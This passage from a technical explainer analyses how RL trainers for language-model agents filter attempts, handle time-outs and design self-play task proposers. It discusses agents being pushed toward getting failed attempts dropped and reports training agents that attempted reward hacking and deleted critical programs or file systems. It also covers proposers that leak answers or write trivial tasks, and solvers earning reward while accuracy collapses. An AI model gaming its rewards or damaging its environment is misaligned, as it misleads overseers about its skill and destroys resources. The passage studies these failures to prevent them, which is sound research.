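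Koh and colleagues' method, AdaSTaR, keeps the filter but changes which questions the model attempts, so that p(x) compensates for a(x). Its sampler first picks the questions the model has gone longest without attempting, and among those, the ones with the lowest solve rate. A second rule brings in easier questions while the model is weak. The sampler updates its records for only a fraction α² of the questions it has just used, where α is the model's current training accuracy. At 50% accuracy, three quarters of those questions keep their old records and are likely to come up again soon. AdaSTaR had the highest test accuracy on all six benchmarks and used 58.6% less compute on average than the most accurate competing method.

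Balancing the data lets in more false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When Koh and colleagues applied only the first rule, the kept data contained 9% more of them on average. The filter checks only the final answer, so it can't catch them, and they are more common on hard questions. The second rule is meant to limit this increase.

The original mix may not be the best target. In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated solve rates from 100 attempts per question and split the questions into three groups at 12.5% and 87.5%. Training a small model on the middle group alone worked 0.2 points better than training on everything, while training on only the easiest or only the hardest questions worked much worse. Spending the whole budget of attempts on the middle group gave the best result. The hard questions in the example above,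 which have a 10% solve rate, would fall in the hardest group, where training helped little.

Making a hundred attempts per question takes too much compute for routine use. The practical version averages eight attempts per question. It uses three on each question to estimate difficulty and gives the rest to questions in the middle group. It beat the best comparison method by 1.4 to 2.2 points on three models. The estimate has to be repeated as the model improves, because a question that is too hard for the model now may belong in the middle group later.

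Xiong and colleagues trained mainly on pairs, each made of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. This removes the tilt towards easy questions, because each question yields as many pairs as it has right answers or wrong answers, whichever is fewer. Questions with solve rates of 10% and 90% therefore yield equally many pairs on average, and questions near 50% yield the most.

Pairs also preserve information about what to avoid, which is lost when only right answers are kept. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to operate websites from screenshots and tested them on sites not seen in training. A version that learned only from successes peaked at a success rate of 39.3%, and one that also learned from failures peaked at 45.4%. With a second model, the rates on the hardest tasks were 5.2% when learning only from successes and 11.3% when also learning from failures.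 Each figure comes from a single run, and the two versions also weighted long attempts differently, so learning from failures may not account for the whole gap.

### Dropping attempts that run out of time

Dropping a time-out under GRPO can matter more than dropping a wrong answer in STaR, even though a time-out usually earns no reward. STaR has no baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward as one, so the result depends on which attempts the trainer includes in that average.

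Suppose that 10% of the agent's attempts at a question end in a right answer, 30% in a wrong answer and 60% in a time-out. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The policy has one adjustable number for each outcome, and the probability of an outcome is proportional to the exponential of its number. The table shows how one small update changes the three probabilities under three treatments of time-outs, in percentage points per unit of step size.

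| Treatment of time-outs | Baseline | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Change in right answers | Change in wrong answers | Change in time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped from baseline and update | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.90 | −1.80 | +0.90 |
| Kept, with a reward of 0 | 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 | +1.26 | +0.18 | −1.44 |
| Counted as 0 in the baseline, left out of the update | 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 | +1.12 | −0.61 | −0.50 |

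When the trainer drops time-outs, the update raises the number for right answers, lowers the number for wrong answers by the same amount and leaves the number for time-outs unchanged. Half of the probability that wrong answers lose goes to right answers and half to time-outs, so time-outs become more common even though the update used none of them.

Time-outs become rarer when the trainer keeps them and scores them zero. They have the same negative advantage as wrong answers but are twice as frequent, so they receive most of the total negative update. If the trainer counts time-outs in the baseline but leaves them out of the update, they still become rarer, but at about a third of the rate.

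One formula covers all three treatments. Let a be the probability that an attempt enters the update, s the probability of a right answer, and b the baseline. The average update is

∇s − b∇a

The first term makes right answers more frequent among all attempts. The second lowers the inclusion probability a, in proportion to the baseline b. If the trainer keeps every attempt, a is always 1 and the second term vanishes, so a baseline does no harm in ordinary training. The term also vanishes in STaR, where b is zero. If the trainer drops time-outs and uses the average over the remaining attempts as the baseline, then b = s/a and the update equals a∇(s/a). The update therefore pushes up s/a, the success rate among the included attempts. That rate rises when the agent gets more answers right, but also when it fails to finish attempts that it would have got wrong.

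This effect does not depend on reward from later rounds, because the second term is part of the current update. Making the learner myopic, as in the previous section, therefore does not prevent it.

In the small model above, the damage is limited. If the trainer keeps dropping time-outs from the training data, they rise to a peak of 63% of attempts, when right answers are as common as wrong ones, and then decline. By the peak, the success rate has risen from 25% to 50% among finished attempts, but only from 10% to 18% among all attempts. The reported rate, which counts only finished attempts, therefore greatly overstates how often the agent succeeds. A real agent could do worse if long deliberation leads to both right answers and time-outs, because reinforcing right answers would then also reinforce time-outs.

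The same rule also changes the mix of questions in the training data. If the agent finishes 95% of its attempts at easy questions and 40% of its attempts at hard ones, a question set that is half easy and half hard produces a training set that is about 70% easy.

### Why trainers drop them anyway

*DAPO* (2025), a revision of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made the best-known case for a length filter. The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics questions, with 16 attempts at each. By default, an answer that reached the length limit earned the same reward as a wrong answer. The team argued that this punishes sound reasoning for being long, which adds noise to the training signal. Excluding these answers from the update raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. The agent had no influence over the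 AIME questions, so the gain did not come from easier data.

DAPO's developers later supplemented the filter with a length penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and grows steadily to its full value of 1 at the limit of 20,480. Adding the penalty raised the score from 38 to 41. It discourages long attempts directly, which the filter does only weakly.

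In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze objects to filtering out overlong attempts. Users don't discard overlong answers, so an agent trained only on the attempts that pass the filter faces a different distribution once people use it. The filter probably also removes more hard questions, since these tend to need longer reasoning. And leaving an attempt out of the update does nothing to discourage it: "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." kalomaze would rather count truncated attempts as failures, or reward short right answers more than long ones. The post quotes the documentation of verl, a training library, as saying that most DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because it overlaps with the length penalty. kalomaze rejects that reasoning because only the penalty changes what training rewards.

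The worked example supports the general objection, but not kalomaze's criticism of DAPO for computing the baseline before it removes the overlong answers, which lets discarded attempts affect the others. DAPO's method corresponds to the last row of the table, where time-outs become rarer. Removing time-outs from the baseline as well would make them more common. A trainer who leaves time-outs out of the update should therefore still count them in the baseline.

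*DAPO* has a second inclusion rule, under which the trainer keeps drawing questions until it has filled the batch with ones that the agent got right in some attempts and wrong in others. With 16 attempts, a question with a solve rate of 90% or 10% passes about 81% of the time, and one with a solve rate of 99% or 1% passes about 15% of the time. The rule therefore favours questions of medium difficulty and treats very easy and very hard ones alike. The agent would have learned nothing from the rejected groups anyway. Adding this rule produced the largest single gain in the project, from 42 to 50, but it makes the average reward on the kept questions hard to interpret, because questions that the agent has mastered drop out of the average.

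Attempts may also be dropped to keep training stable. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over several turns. Program output differs from the text the models learned from, and after reading it they sometimes produced very improbable words and then nonsense. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and, for attempts with a negative advantage, doesn't limit how large that ratio can grow. A token whose old probability was tiny can therefore cause a very large update, and training can collapse.

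SimpleTIR excludes an entire attempt from the training update if it contains a void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer. Filters based on token probabilities or on the importance ratio did not stabilise training. With the void-turn filter, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.5 on AIME 2024, against 22.1 for a text-only comparison model, although that gap also includes the benefit of running code.

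Xue and colleagues point out that void turns are rare in successful attempts, so the filter removes mostly failures. They report that when they kept those failures, one negative reward for the whole attempt penalized the good early turns along with the late breakdown, and the models went back to answering in a single turn. Scoring every failure can thus discourage difficult behaviour that the trainer wants.

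Later projects mix the two treatments. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that search the web to answer questions. Between 10% and 15% of attempts exceeded the limit on tokens or turns. These were left out of the update but counted in the baseline with a reward of −0.2, compared with 0 for a properly formatted wrong answer and 1.2 for a right one. The negative reward lowers the baseline, which weakens the push towards being dropped. At the rates in the worked example, the baseline would be 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0, and the unwanted term would vanish. In the actual training, far fewer attempts exceeded the limit, so the baseline is usually positive and part of the push remains.

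Zeng and colleagues treated malformed tool calls, such as a search request with a missing comma, differently. At first they returned the error message and let the agent continue. After about 40 updates, a smaller model often collapsed and made large numbers of malformed calls. The researchers then ended any attempt containing a malformed call immediately, penalized it, and included it in the update. A trainer can thus leave one kind of failure out of training and penalize another in the same run, depending on which kind the agent should learn to avoid.

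*OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a project on search agents that handle images and text, keeps the part of a failed attempt before the fatal error for training. If the attempt scored below its group's average, its advantage is negative, and the trainer raises it to zero. This happened to 91.8% of fatally failed attempts, and the other 8.2% kept their positive advantages. The developers call the result a "controlled positive bias" and argue that it does little harm, because the surviving attempts resemble good ones and the ranking among the other attempts doesn't change. But the ranking that matters here is between fatal failures and ordinary ones. An ordinary failure can still have a negative advantage and a fatal one can't, so the update discourages fatal errors only indirectly.

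### Failures that are not the agent's fault

Dropping attempts is safe if the agent's behaviour has no effect on which ones the trainer drops, because ∇a in the formula is then zero. For example, a server that loses one request in fifty at random changes neither the direction of the update nor the mix of cases. It is hard to tell whether a particular failure was independent of the agent's behaviour.

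*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way of deciding which attempts to train on. The model, iCoder, writes chip designs and programs for graphics processors, and an AI agent ran most of its development within limits that people had set. Compiling and testing the code sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to the model. In one case a test tried to open a missing input file before it reached the model's design, and in another the simulator was the wrong version. Scoring these attempts as zero would penalize the model for faults in the test system, but dropping every attempt that lacked a verdict would remove the penalty for code that crashed the tests.

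The iCoder trainer uses a closed list of infrastructure errors:

1. If the failure is on the list, the trainer runs the test again.
2. If there is still no verdict, the attempt receives a reward of −1. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this value only marks the verdict as missing.
3. The trainer leaves marked attempts out of both the baseline and the update.
4. Any failure that is not on the list counts against the model.
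5. If too many attempts lack a verdict, training stops.

How the rules treat unlisted crashes matters more than how long the list is. An unfamiliar kind of crash counts as the model's failure until somebody adds it to the list, so the model can't avoid a penalty by finding a new way to break the tests. Listed events are harder to judge when either the model or the testing system could have caused them. For example, Yang and colleagues mention simulation time-outs among the events that can prevent a verdict, but a faulty chip design can also make a simulation run forever. Their rules require the trainer to identify the cause independently of the model's code, and a wrong diagnosis could still let the model avoid a penalty.

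They also considered giving an unjudged attempt the average reward of its group. This keeps the average the same but shrinks the standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. In a group of eight attempts with three right, three wrong and two unjudged, a right answer has a normalised advantage of 1.00 if the unjudged attempts are removed and 1.15 if they are given the average. The six judged attempts therefore receive more weight without any additional evidence.

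A different filter in the same project, a limit on the length of the task description, removed only a few training examples but silently removed more than two thirds of one validation set. The reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest descriptions in that set until Yang and colleagues raised the limit. The agent did not cause this shift, but the score was misleading in the same way as when an agent does.

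The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a trainer that logs a reason for each failure and drops attempts that failed because of an environment fault, such as a container crash or file-system error. If more than half of a group remains, the trainer duplicates valid attempts to refill it. Otherwise, it discards the whole group. Tasks with fragile environments therefore appear less often in training. With groups of eight, a task that loses 10% of its attempts on average has its group kept more than 99% of the time, compared with 36% for a task that loses half.

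DeepSeek made the opposite choice, and its trainer counts an attempt as failed if the agent crashes its environment. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents in training frequently attempted reward hacking or crashed their environments by accident. Some deleted critical programs, and some removed the entire file system. A container crash or file-system error can therefore be the agent's fault. A trainer that classifies failures by their symptoms will excuse some that the agent caused, but one that counts every crash against the agent will sometimes penalize it for a crash it didn't cause.

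A third option is to repeat the attempt. In Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.rl.RetryOnFailure*, a component of a training library, a failed or timed-out attempt restarts in a fresh environment, up to three times by default. If the retries run out, the error stops the run, to avoid what the documentation calls "partial-group bias". Repeating attempts avoids skewing the data only if the agent did not cause the failures. If the agent tends to run out of time, repeating until an attempt finishes gives the same mix of right and wrong answers as dropping the time-outs. The hard stop limits this effect, because an agent that often times out will end the run instead of changing the data unnoticed.

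### When short attempts arrive first

Long tasks create a selection effect even if the trainer discards no attempts. In synchronous training, each update waits for the slowest attempt in the batch, which leaves most of the hardware idle. Asynchronous training updates the agent as soon as enough attempts have finished, while the others continue. Short attempts finish first, so they dominate the early updates.

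Suppose a trainer keeps 100 attempts running, initially half easy and half hard, and replaces each finished attempt with a new one that is equally likely to be easy or hard. Easy attempts take one hour and hard ones take five. About 94 attempts finish in the first four hours, all of them easy. The first hard attempts finish in the fifth hour. In the long run, the mix of finished attempts approaches half and half, because every attempt eventually finishes. This temporary bias comes early in training, when the agent's behavior may still be changing quickly.

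The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes two remedies that Upstage used to keep the agent from learning a spurious link between the length of an answer and its reward. Before the first update, the trainer collects several batches' worth of attempts, which gives long ones time to finish. For each update, it then sorts the waiting attempts by length, divides them into bins and draws one from each bin, so that every batch covers the full range of lengths among them. The bins prevent the trainer from taking only the earliest arrivals, but they can't supply long attempts that haven't arrived yet, so the initial wait is also needed.

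*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports the same early bias and two other remedies. The trainer can discard some of the short attempts that return first, which lowers their inclusion probability until longer ones catch up. It can also limit how many attempts from each dataset run at once. These limits must account for attempt length, because a dataset's hourly output is the number of its attempts running divided by the hours each one takes. With 50 easy and 50 hard attempts always running in the example above, 50 easy ones and 10 hard ones would finish each hour, and 83% of the data would be easy. Equal shares would require running five times as many hard attempts as easy ones. Neither developer reports the size of the bias or the results of a run without the remedies.

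The bias becomes permanent if the trainer also rejects old data. The agent keeps changing during a long attempt, so part of that attempt comes from an outdated version of the policy. Many trainers therefore reject attempts that are more than a set number of updates old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) observes that a long attempt can exceed such a limit because several updates happen while it runs. In the example, if the trainer updates the agent every two hours and accepts attempts at most one update old, it rejects every five-hour attempt, because each spans at least two updates. The inclusion probability of hard cases is then zero, so none appear in the training data.

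Upstage's trainer softens the cut-off by dating each token separately. It accepts an attempt if a large enough fraction of its tokens is recent, and it excludes only the outdated tokens from the update. A five-hour attempt that began just after an update would keep its last three hours and lose its first two. This saves many long attempts that a stricter rule would reject, but it introduces a smaller bias within them, because the agent gets less training on how to begin a long task than on how to finish one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* likewise reports leaving out tokens that are too old and limiting the overall share of outdated data.

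Discarding attempts that are too old can also affect the agent's incentives, because a failing attempt goes unpenalized if it runs past the age limit, just like a time-out that the trainer drops. Whether this matters depends on how the trainer treats expired attempts in the baseline.

### From a biased sample to an agent that exploits it

Measurements by Ding and colleagues and by Koh and colleagues show that selection changes the data. The formula for time-outs shows that some rules also push the agent towards having its attempts dropped. In the terms of the previous section, those rules reveal the incentive to the learner. There is less evidence on whether agents in real training runs pursue that incentive.

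The closest experimental evidence comes from a rule that reduces the influence of failed attempts on training without removing them. The usual form of GRPO for tasks with many steps divides each attempt's update by its number of steps. Bai and colleagues found that failed attempts on websites averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, so each step of a failure received about 2.4 times less weight than each step of a success. Under this rule, the agents' attempts stayed longer and their written responses grew to about 240 tokens per step. When Bai and colleagues divided every attempt's update by the same constant instead, attempts and responses both became shorter, and the success rate stayed about the same. The agents had kept a wasteful habit, which appears mainly in failures, because the usual rule barely discouraged it. The habit did not raise their scores.

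kalomaze offers a second possible example, from Open-R1, an attempt by the company Hugging Face to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 model in the open. Its developers considered a length filter essential to stability. They then found that training rewards rose while results on separate tests got worse, which is what a drift towards easy cases would look like. They first suspected a mismatch between training and test questions, or a difference in difficulty, and later reported that larger batches had solved the problem. kalomaze reads their plots as showing one run still heading for collapse at the largest batch size, and suspects the filter, but concedes that too many other factors changed to prove it.

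The crashes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* show that agents can end their own attempts by breaking the environment. DeepSeek describes the crashes as unintentional and its trainer scores them as failures, so they aren't evidence that agents learn to do this to escape a bad grade. None of the training reports described here documents an agent that learned to get its bad attempts dropped. Demonstrating this convincingly would need two matched runs, one that drops time-outs and one that scores them zero. If time-outs rose only in the first run, and mainly on questions the agent would otherwise answer wrongly, the dropping rule would be the likely cause.

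## What happens when the agent writes its own tasks?

An agent that writes its own tasks sets p(x), the share of each kind of case, and could fill its training with tasks it can already solve.

Developers take this risk because a model that has mastered a fixed collection of tasks needs harder ones, and people write them slowly. In self-play for language models, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and a verifier program grades the answers. Training then updates both the proposer and the solver.

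### One model in two roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model this way without any human-written tasks. They built each task from a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and supplies the rest. It predicts the output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes the program from examples and a short hint. A round of training runs as follows:

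1. The trainer shows the proposer some of its own earlier tasks and asks for a different one. At the very start, the only example is a program that returns its input unchanged.
2. The proposer writes a program and an input. For program-writing tasks, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and the hint.
3. Python runs the program. The task passes if the program finishes without an error and returns something, uses no package on a banned list, and gives the same output on a second run. That output becomes the answer key.
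4. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
5. The trainer rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer according to how often the solver succeeded, then updates the model on both.

Step 3 is a data gate, a check on which self-written tasks may enter training. Tasks that pass go into a store regardless of the reward they earned, and the trainer draws on the store when a round yields too few valid tasks.

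Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward for a valid task is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

and a proposal that fails the gate gets −1. Hard tasks therefore earn more than easy ones, but tasks that the solver always or never solves earn nothing.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model and tested it on nine public benchmarks, three in coding and six in mathematics. Its average score rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-selected mathematics questions, reached 48.6. The proposer could not influence the benchmarks, so the gain is real skill. Most of the gain came in mathematics, which the model had never practised.

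Rewarding the proposer contributed little to these results. In a test with a related 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role and let the model keep writing tasks without reward. The model averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer lowered the average more, to 43.8.

Zhao and colleagues write their overall objective as the proposer's reward for a task plus λ times s, the solver's success rate on it. Taken literally, this would cancel the preference for hard tasks. With λ = 1, the sum is (1 − s) + s = 1 for a task that the solver sometimes solves and 0 + 1 = 1 for a task that it always solves. With a larger λ, trivial tasks would be worth the most. The actual training avoids this because each output receives only the reward for its own role. A proposal gets no credit for the solver's right answers, so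 the update leaves out Σ s∇p, the push towards easier cases from the first section. An outer loop that ranked models by their total reward could bring that push back.

### What each reward pays for

The simplest reward for the proposer would be the solver's success rate, s. The proposer would then get the highest reward for tasks the solver never fails, such as running a program that returns its input unchanged. Even a myopic proposer would learn to write such tasks, because the reward is immediate.

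Trivial tasks appear even when the reward favours difficulty. Zhao and colleagues tried to make programs harder by requiring each new program f to use an older program g, but the model often wrote an f that simply returned g(x). Some programs also contained global variables that revealed the answer. Performance in self-play fell when the researchers removed these variables, and also when they removed comments. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comments carry hints from the proposer to the solver, which make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

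If the reward is reversed, so that the proposer always earns 1 − s, it favours tasks that nobody can solve. This problem arose in research on generating game levels before it arose with language models. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a network to lay out small mazes by placing an agent, a goal and walls. A network rewarded for the agent's failure could raise its reward by walling off the goal.

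Their remedy was regret, the gap between what an agent achieved and what it could have achieved. To estimate it, they trained a second agent, the antagonist, on the same mazes as the first agent, the protagonist:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

where U is an agent's return. Both agents get nothing from an impossible maze and both succeed in a trivial one, so the regret is zero in either case. The network gains only from mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. If the return includes a bonus for speed, the easiest such maze pays the most, because the antagonist finishes it fastest, and difficulty therefore rises gradually. On two hand-made test mazes, protagonists trained this way succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against the failure-seeking network succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts never succeeded.

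The proposer reward in Zhao and colleagues' method is an estimate of regret. Dennis and colleagues estimated regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. Their formula gives the proposer reward when grades are 0 or 1 and one solver, with average score s, acts as both antagonist and protagonist. If any attempt succeeds, the solver's best score is 1 and the difference is 1 − s, and if every attempt fails, the difference is 0.

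A gap between the best attempt and the average can also come from luck. If the solver's true chance of success on a task is q and it makes n independent attempts, the average proposer reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward peaks at about 0.65, when q, the chance that a guess matches the recorded output, is about 0.26. If a program prints one of four results at random and the solver spreads its guesses evenly over them, each guess matches a quarter of the time. The proposer then gets almost the maximum reward for a task with nothing to learn. Running the program twice to check that the outputs match catches only some of these tasks. A program with two equally likely outputs passes the check half the time, and one that gives an unusual output in a tenth of its runs passes 82% of the time.

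The peak also makes the solver's average score on self-written tasks a poor measure of its skill. A proposer that aims for a 26% success rate will write harder tasks as the solver improves, so the average should stay roughly the same. Researchers therefore judge these systems on outside tests.

Some training methods reward agreement instead of checking answers against an answer key. The solver answers the same question several times, and the reward for each answer is the share of attempts that gave that answer. This can work if right answers match one another more often than wrong ones do. But a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one if the solver gives it just as consistently, and the tasks with the highest rewards are those on which the solver's answers agree most.

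### Seven configurations, with and without a gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, asked whether the reward or the data gate keeps self-play stable. They trained one model with 4 billion parameters in both roles for up to 700 updates, using GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt. They varied three things:

- The solver earned reward either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with its other attempts.
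- The proposer always earned 1 minus the solver's pass rate, but the pass rate came from comparison either with the true output or with an output that the proposer itself claimed.
- The gate either admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or admitted every response that the trainer could parse.

Each configuration ran on two kinds of task. In the coding task, the solver predicts what a Python program prints. The other task has the same structure but uses a tiny invented language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. The model had not seen this language in earlier training, and every valid expression in it has exactly one whole number as its result, so a collapse on this task can't be due to quirks of Python.

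| Proposer's pass rate checked against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
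| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the gate learned, while scores in every run without it fell to almost zero, regardless of the rewards. The runs without a gate also collapsed on two related tests, predicting inputs and writing code. With the gate, a solver that never saw an answer key performed nearly as well as one that saw it.

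The results on the invented language are more mixed. With the gate off, solvers rewarded for agreement fell below their starting point, but solvers graded on true outputs stayed about where they began. Pu and colleagues infer that the language itself acts as a gate, because it can't produce an ambiguous task. Each accuracy comes from 150 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. The two collapses are therefore clear, but the gains with the gate on are small enough to be partly noise, and 0.58 without a gate is hard to tell from 0.60 with one.

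On Python, the score of truth-graded solvers fell from 0.14 to 0.002. Without a gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward became uninformative. That explains why the solver stopped improving, but not why it lost nearly all the skill it started with, because GRPO doesn't change the model when every attempt earns the same reward. The fall suggests that the solver learned something harmful from the bad tasks, or that learning to propose tasks made it worse at solving them, since one network does both. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

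### The self-consistency trap

Suppose a solver is rewarded for agreement, so that each answer earns the fraction of attempts that gave it. If 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other 6 give the right one, the wrong answers earn 10/16 = 0.625 each and the right ones 6/16 = 0.375. The group average is 0.53, so the wrong answers have an advantage of +0.09 and the right ones −0.16. The update makes the wrong answer more common, which increases its reward on the next attempt. Once all 16 attempts agree, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the training signal will not move the solver away from the wrong answer.

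Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy. In both runs with an agreement reward and no gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within about 200 updates, so the solver was earning almost full reward while getting almost everything wrong. None of the other self-play experiments described here shows a score rising without skill more clearly. The grades are wrong, and the tasks the agent writes affect how wrong they are.

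Even with the gate, a solver that gave the same answer to every valid program would earn full reward. But the gate seems to change the direction of early training. Correct answers to a program with one definite output all match, so the most common answer is often right even when the solver is usually wrong. This explanation is an inference from the results. Pu and colleagues show that the gate kept the gap near zero for as long as they trained, but they don't prove that it always would.

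Their most surprising result is that, with an agreement-rewarded solver and no gate, a proposer rewarded using true outputs caused collapse in fewer updates than one that relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer checked against the truth writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree. The solver then reaches full agreement sooner, whether or not its answers are correct.

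The evidence for the paradox is thin. It rests on the speed of two Python runs that ended at nearly the same accuracy, 0.002 and 0.007. In the invented language, the final results point the other way, since the run with the truth-checked proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18. The explanation also seems to conflict with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. Measuring how fast agreement grows on clean and ambiguous tasks separately would show which is right. The experiment does establish that knowing the truth in one role didn't protect the other.

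### When the gate leaks

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky gate, which admitted every valid program and each invalid one with probability ε. They used the configuration with the least access to truth, in which the solver was rewarded for agreement and the proposer relied on its own claims.

With ε at 0.05, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate Python questions fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at an ε of 0.20, then dropped to 0.004 at 0.40. The damage to training was therefore visible in the gap at a much lower ε than in the test scores.

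A broader test set, which mixed in easier and different questions, hid the collapse. At a leak of 0.40, the average on this set was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it dropped below the starting value only at 0.70. But with a strict gate the same average reached 0.619, so nearly all of the gain was already gone at a leak of 0.40.

Even a small leak can make invalid tasks a large share of the training data when valid proposals are rare. The formula from the previous section applies, with the gate's pass rate as the inclusion probability. If 90% of proposals are invalid and 5% of those get through, the gate admits 4.5 invalid tasks for every 10 valid ones, so 31% of admitted tasks are invalid. The solver then learns from the invalid tasks, and the change in its behaviour affects what the proposer is rewarded for and writes next. Theory on noisy graders for fixed tasks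 would predict no breakdown at any leak below 1. Pu and colleagues saw collapse at a much smaller leak, and they attribute the difference to this feedback.

The drawback of a strict gate is that the proposer runs out of new material. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training pool. In the run graded on true outputs throughout, learning was fast for the first 160 updates, slower until about update 440 while the solver practised on stored tasks, and then stalled. Loosening the gate did not help, as the share of admitted proposals stayed flat for leaks up to 0.20. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the proposer's failure to find new tasks of suitable difficulty. Outside tasks might relieve the shortage.

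Another run kept the gate strict for 150 updates and then allowed a leak of 0.05. It kept up with the strict run until update 400, then fell to 0.42 at update 450, when the strict run stood at 0.67. The same leak had done almost no harm when applied from the start. A later start should not make a leak more harmful, so the difference may be due to chance variation between runs.

### Rewards for useful difficulty

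Most other work on self-play has tried to improve the reward. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, trained agents to act in a text-based household, a text-based science laboratory, and AppWorld, a simulated set of apps whose human-written tasks took its developers five months. Their proposer has to carry out a task before it can set it. It explores the environment, announces a goal, reaches it, and marks useful intermediate states as subtasks. The final state becomes the answer key, so every task has at least one known solution. The proposer's reward is

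R = 1 − |2p − 1| + w₁K + w₂A

where p is the solver's success rate, K the number of distinct subtasks, A the number of different kinds of action the proposer used, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The difficulty term peaks at a success rate of 50%. An invalid proposal gets zero. A rule-based gate also keeps out malformed tasks, repeated subtasks, and tasks that mention objects absent from the proposer's own attempt.

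Without human-written tasks, this method reached 85.1% success in the household environment, compared with 66.4% for the strongest rival self-play method. A 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of AppWorld tasks, close to the 62.7% it reached when trained on human-written tasks. In a simpler version, the proposer wrote tasks without acting, and the solver's most common final state served as the answer key. That version reached only 4.8% in the science environment, below the untrained model's 7.0%. Having the proposer act raised the score to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%.

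Rewarding the proposer for subtasks could lead it to pad its tasks with pointless steps. The average number of declared subtasks rose from 0.8 to 2.3 during training. But Liu and colleagues traced which steps contributed to the final result and found that a larger share did when they rewarded subtasks, which is evidence against padding. The solver also earned partial credit for completed subtasks, so it's unclear how much of the 18-point gain came from the proposer's reward.

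Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, aimed at a narrower band of difficulty. They count a task as useful if a given solver succeeds in one, two or three of eight attempts. Measuring this for every proposal is expensive, because a single attempt at a software-engineering task can take tens of minutes. They therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a frozen language model as it processes a task and predicts whether the task is in the band. The proposer's reward is

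R = a fixed penalty if the task is invalid, and ℓ(x) if it is valid

where ℓ(x) is the probe's score for task x. The share of useful coding tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a solver with 3 billion parameters, and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. For software bugs planted in code that neither the probe nor the proposer had trained on, it rose from 9.8% to 19.6%.

A good part of the first improvement came from the share of valid coding tasks rising from 67% to 91%. If invalid proposals count as misses, the useful share of valid tasks rose only from 15% to 22%. Wolf and colleagues also tried dropping the validity check from the reward and softening the probe's score, but the strict check with the raw score gave the best balance of usefulness and variety. Their proposer also concentrated on one topic, which a validity check can't detect. About 74% of its coding tasks were about sorting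 after training, compared with 32% before. Taking the lower score of two probes reduced this to 69% but lost some of the gain. The solver was fixed throughout, so the experiment shows that the proposer found tasks of the intended difficulty, but not that any solver learned more from them.

Tasks of equal difficulty can differ in what they teach. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces difficulty with an estimate of whether practice on a task would help with a chosen goal. Training on an example moves the model's parameters in a direction called the gradient. The method computes the gradient for a verified solution to the proposed task and the gradient for solutions to a set of reference problems, then rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between them:

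r = cos(g(task), g(reference))

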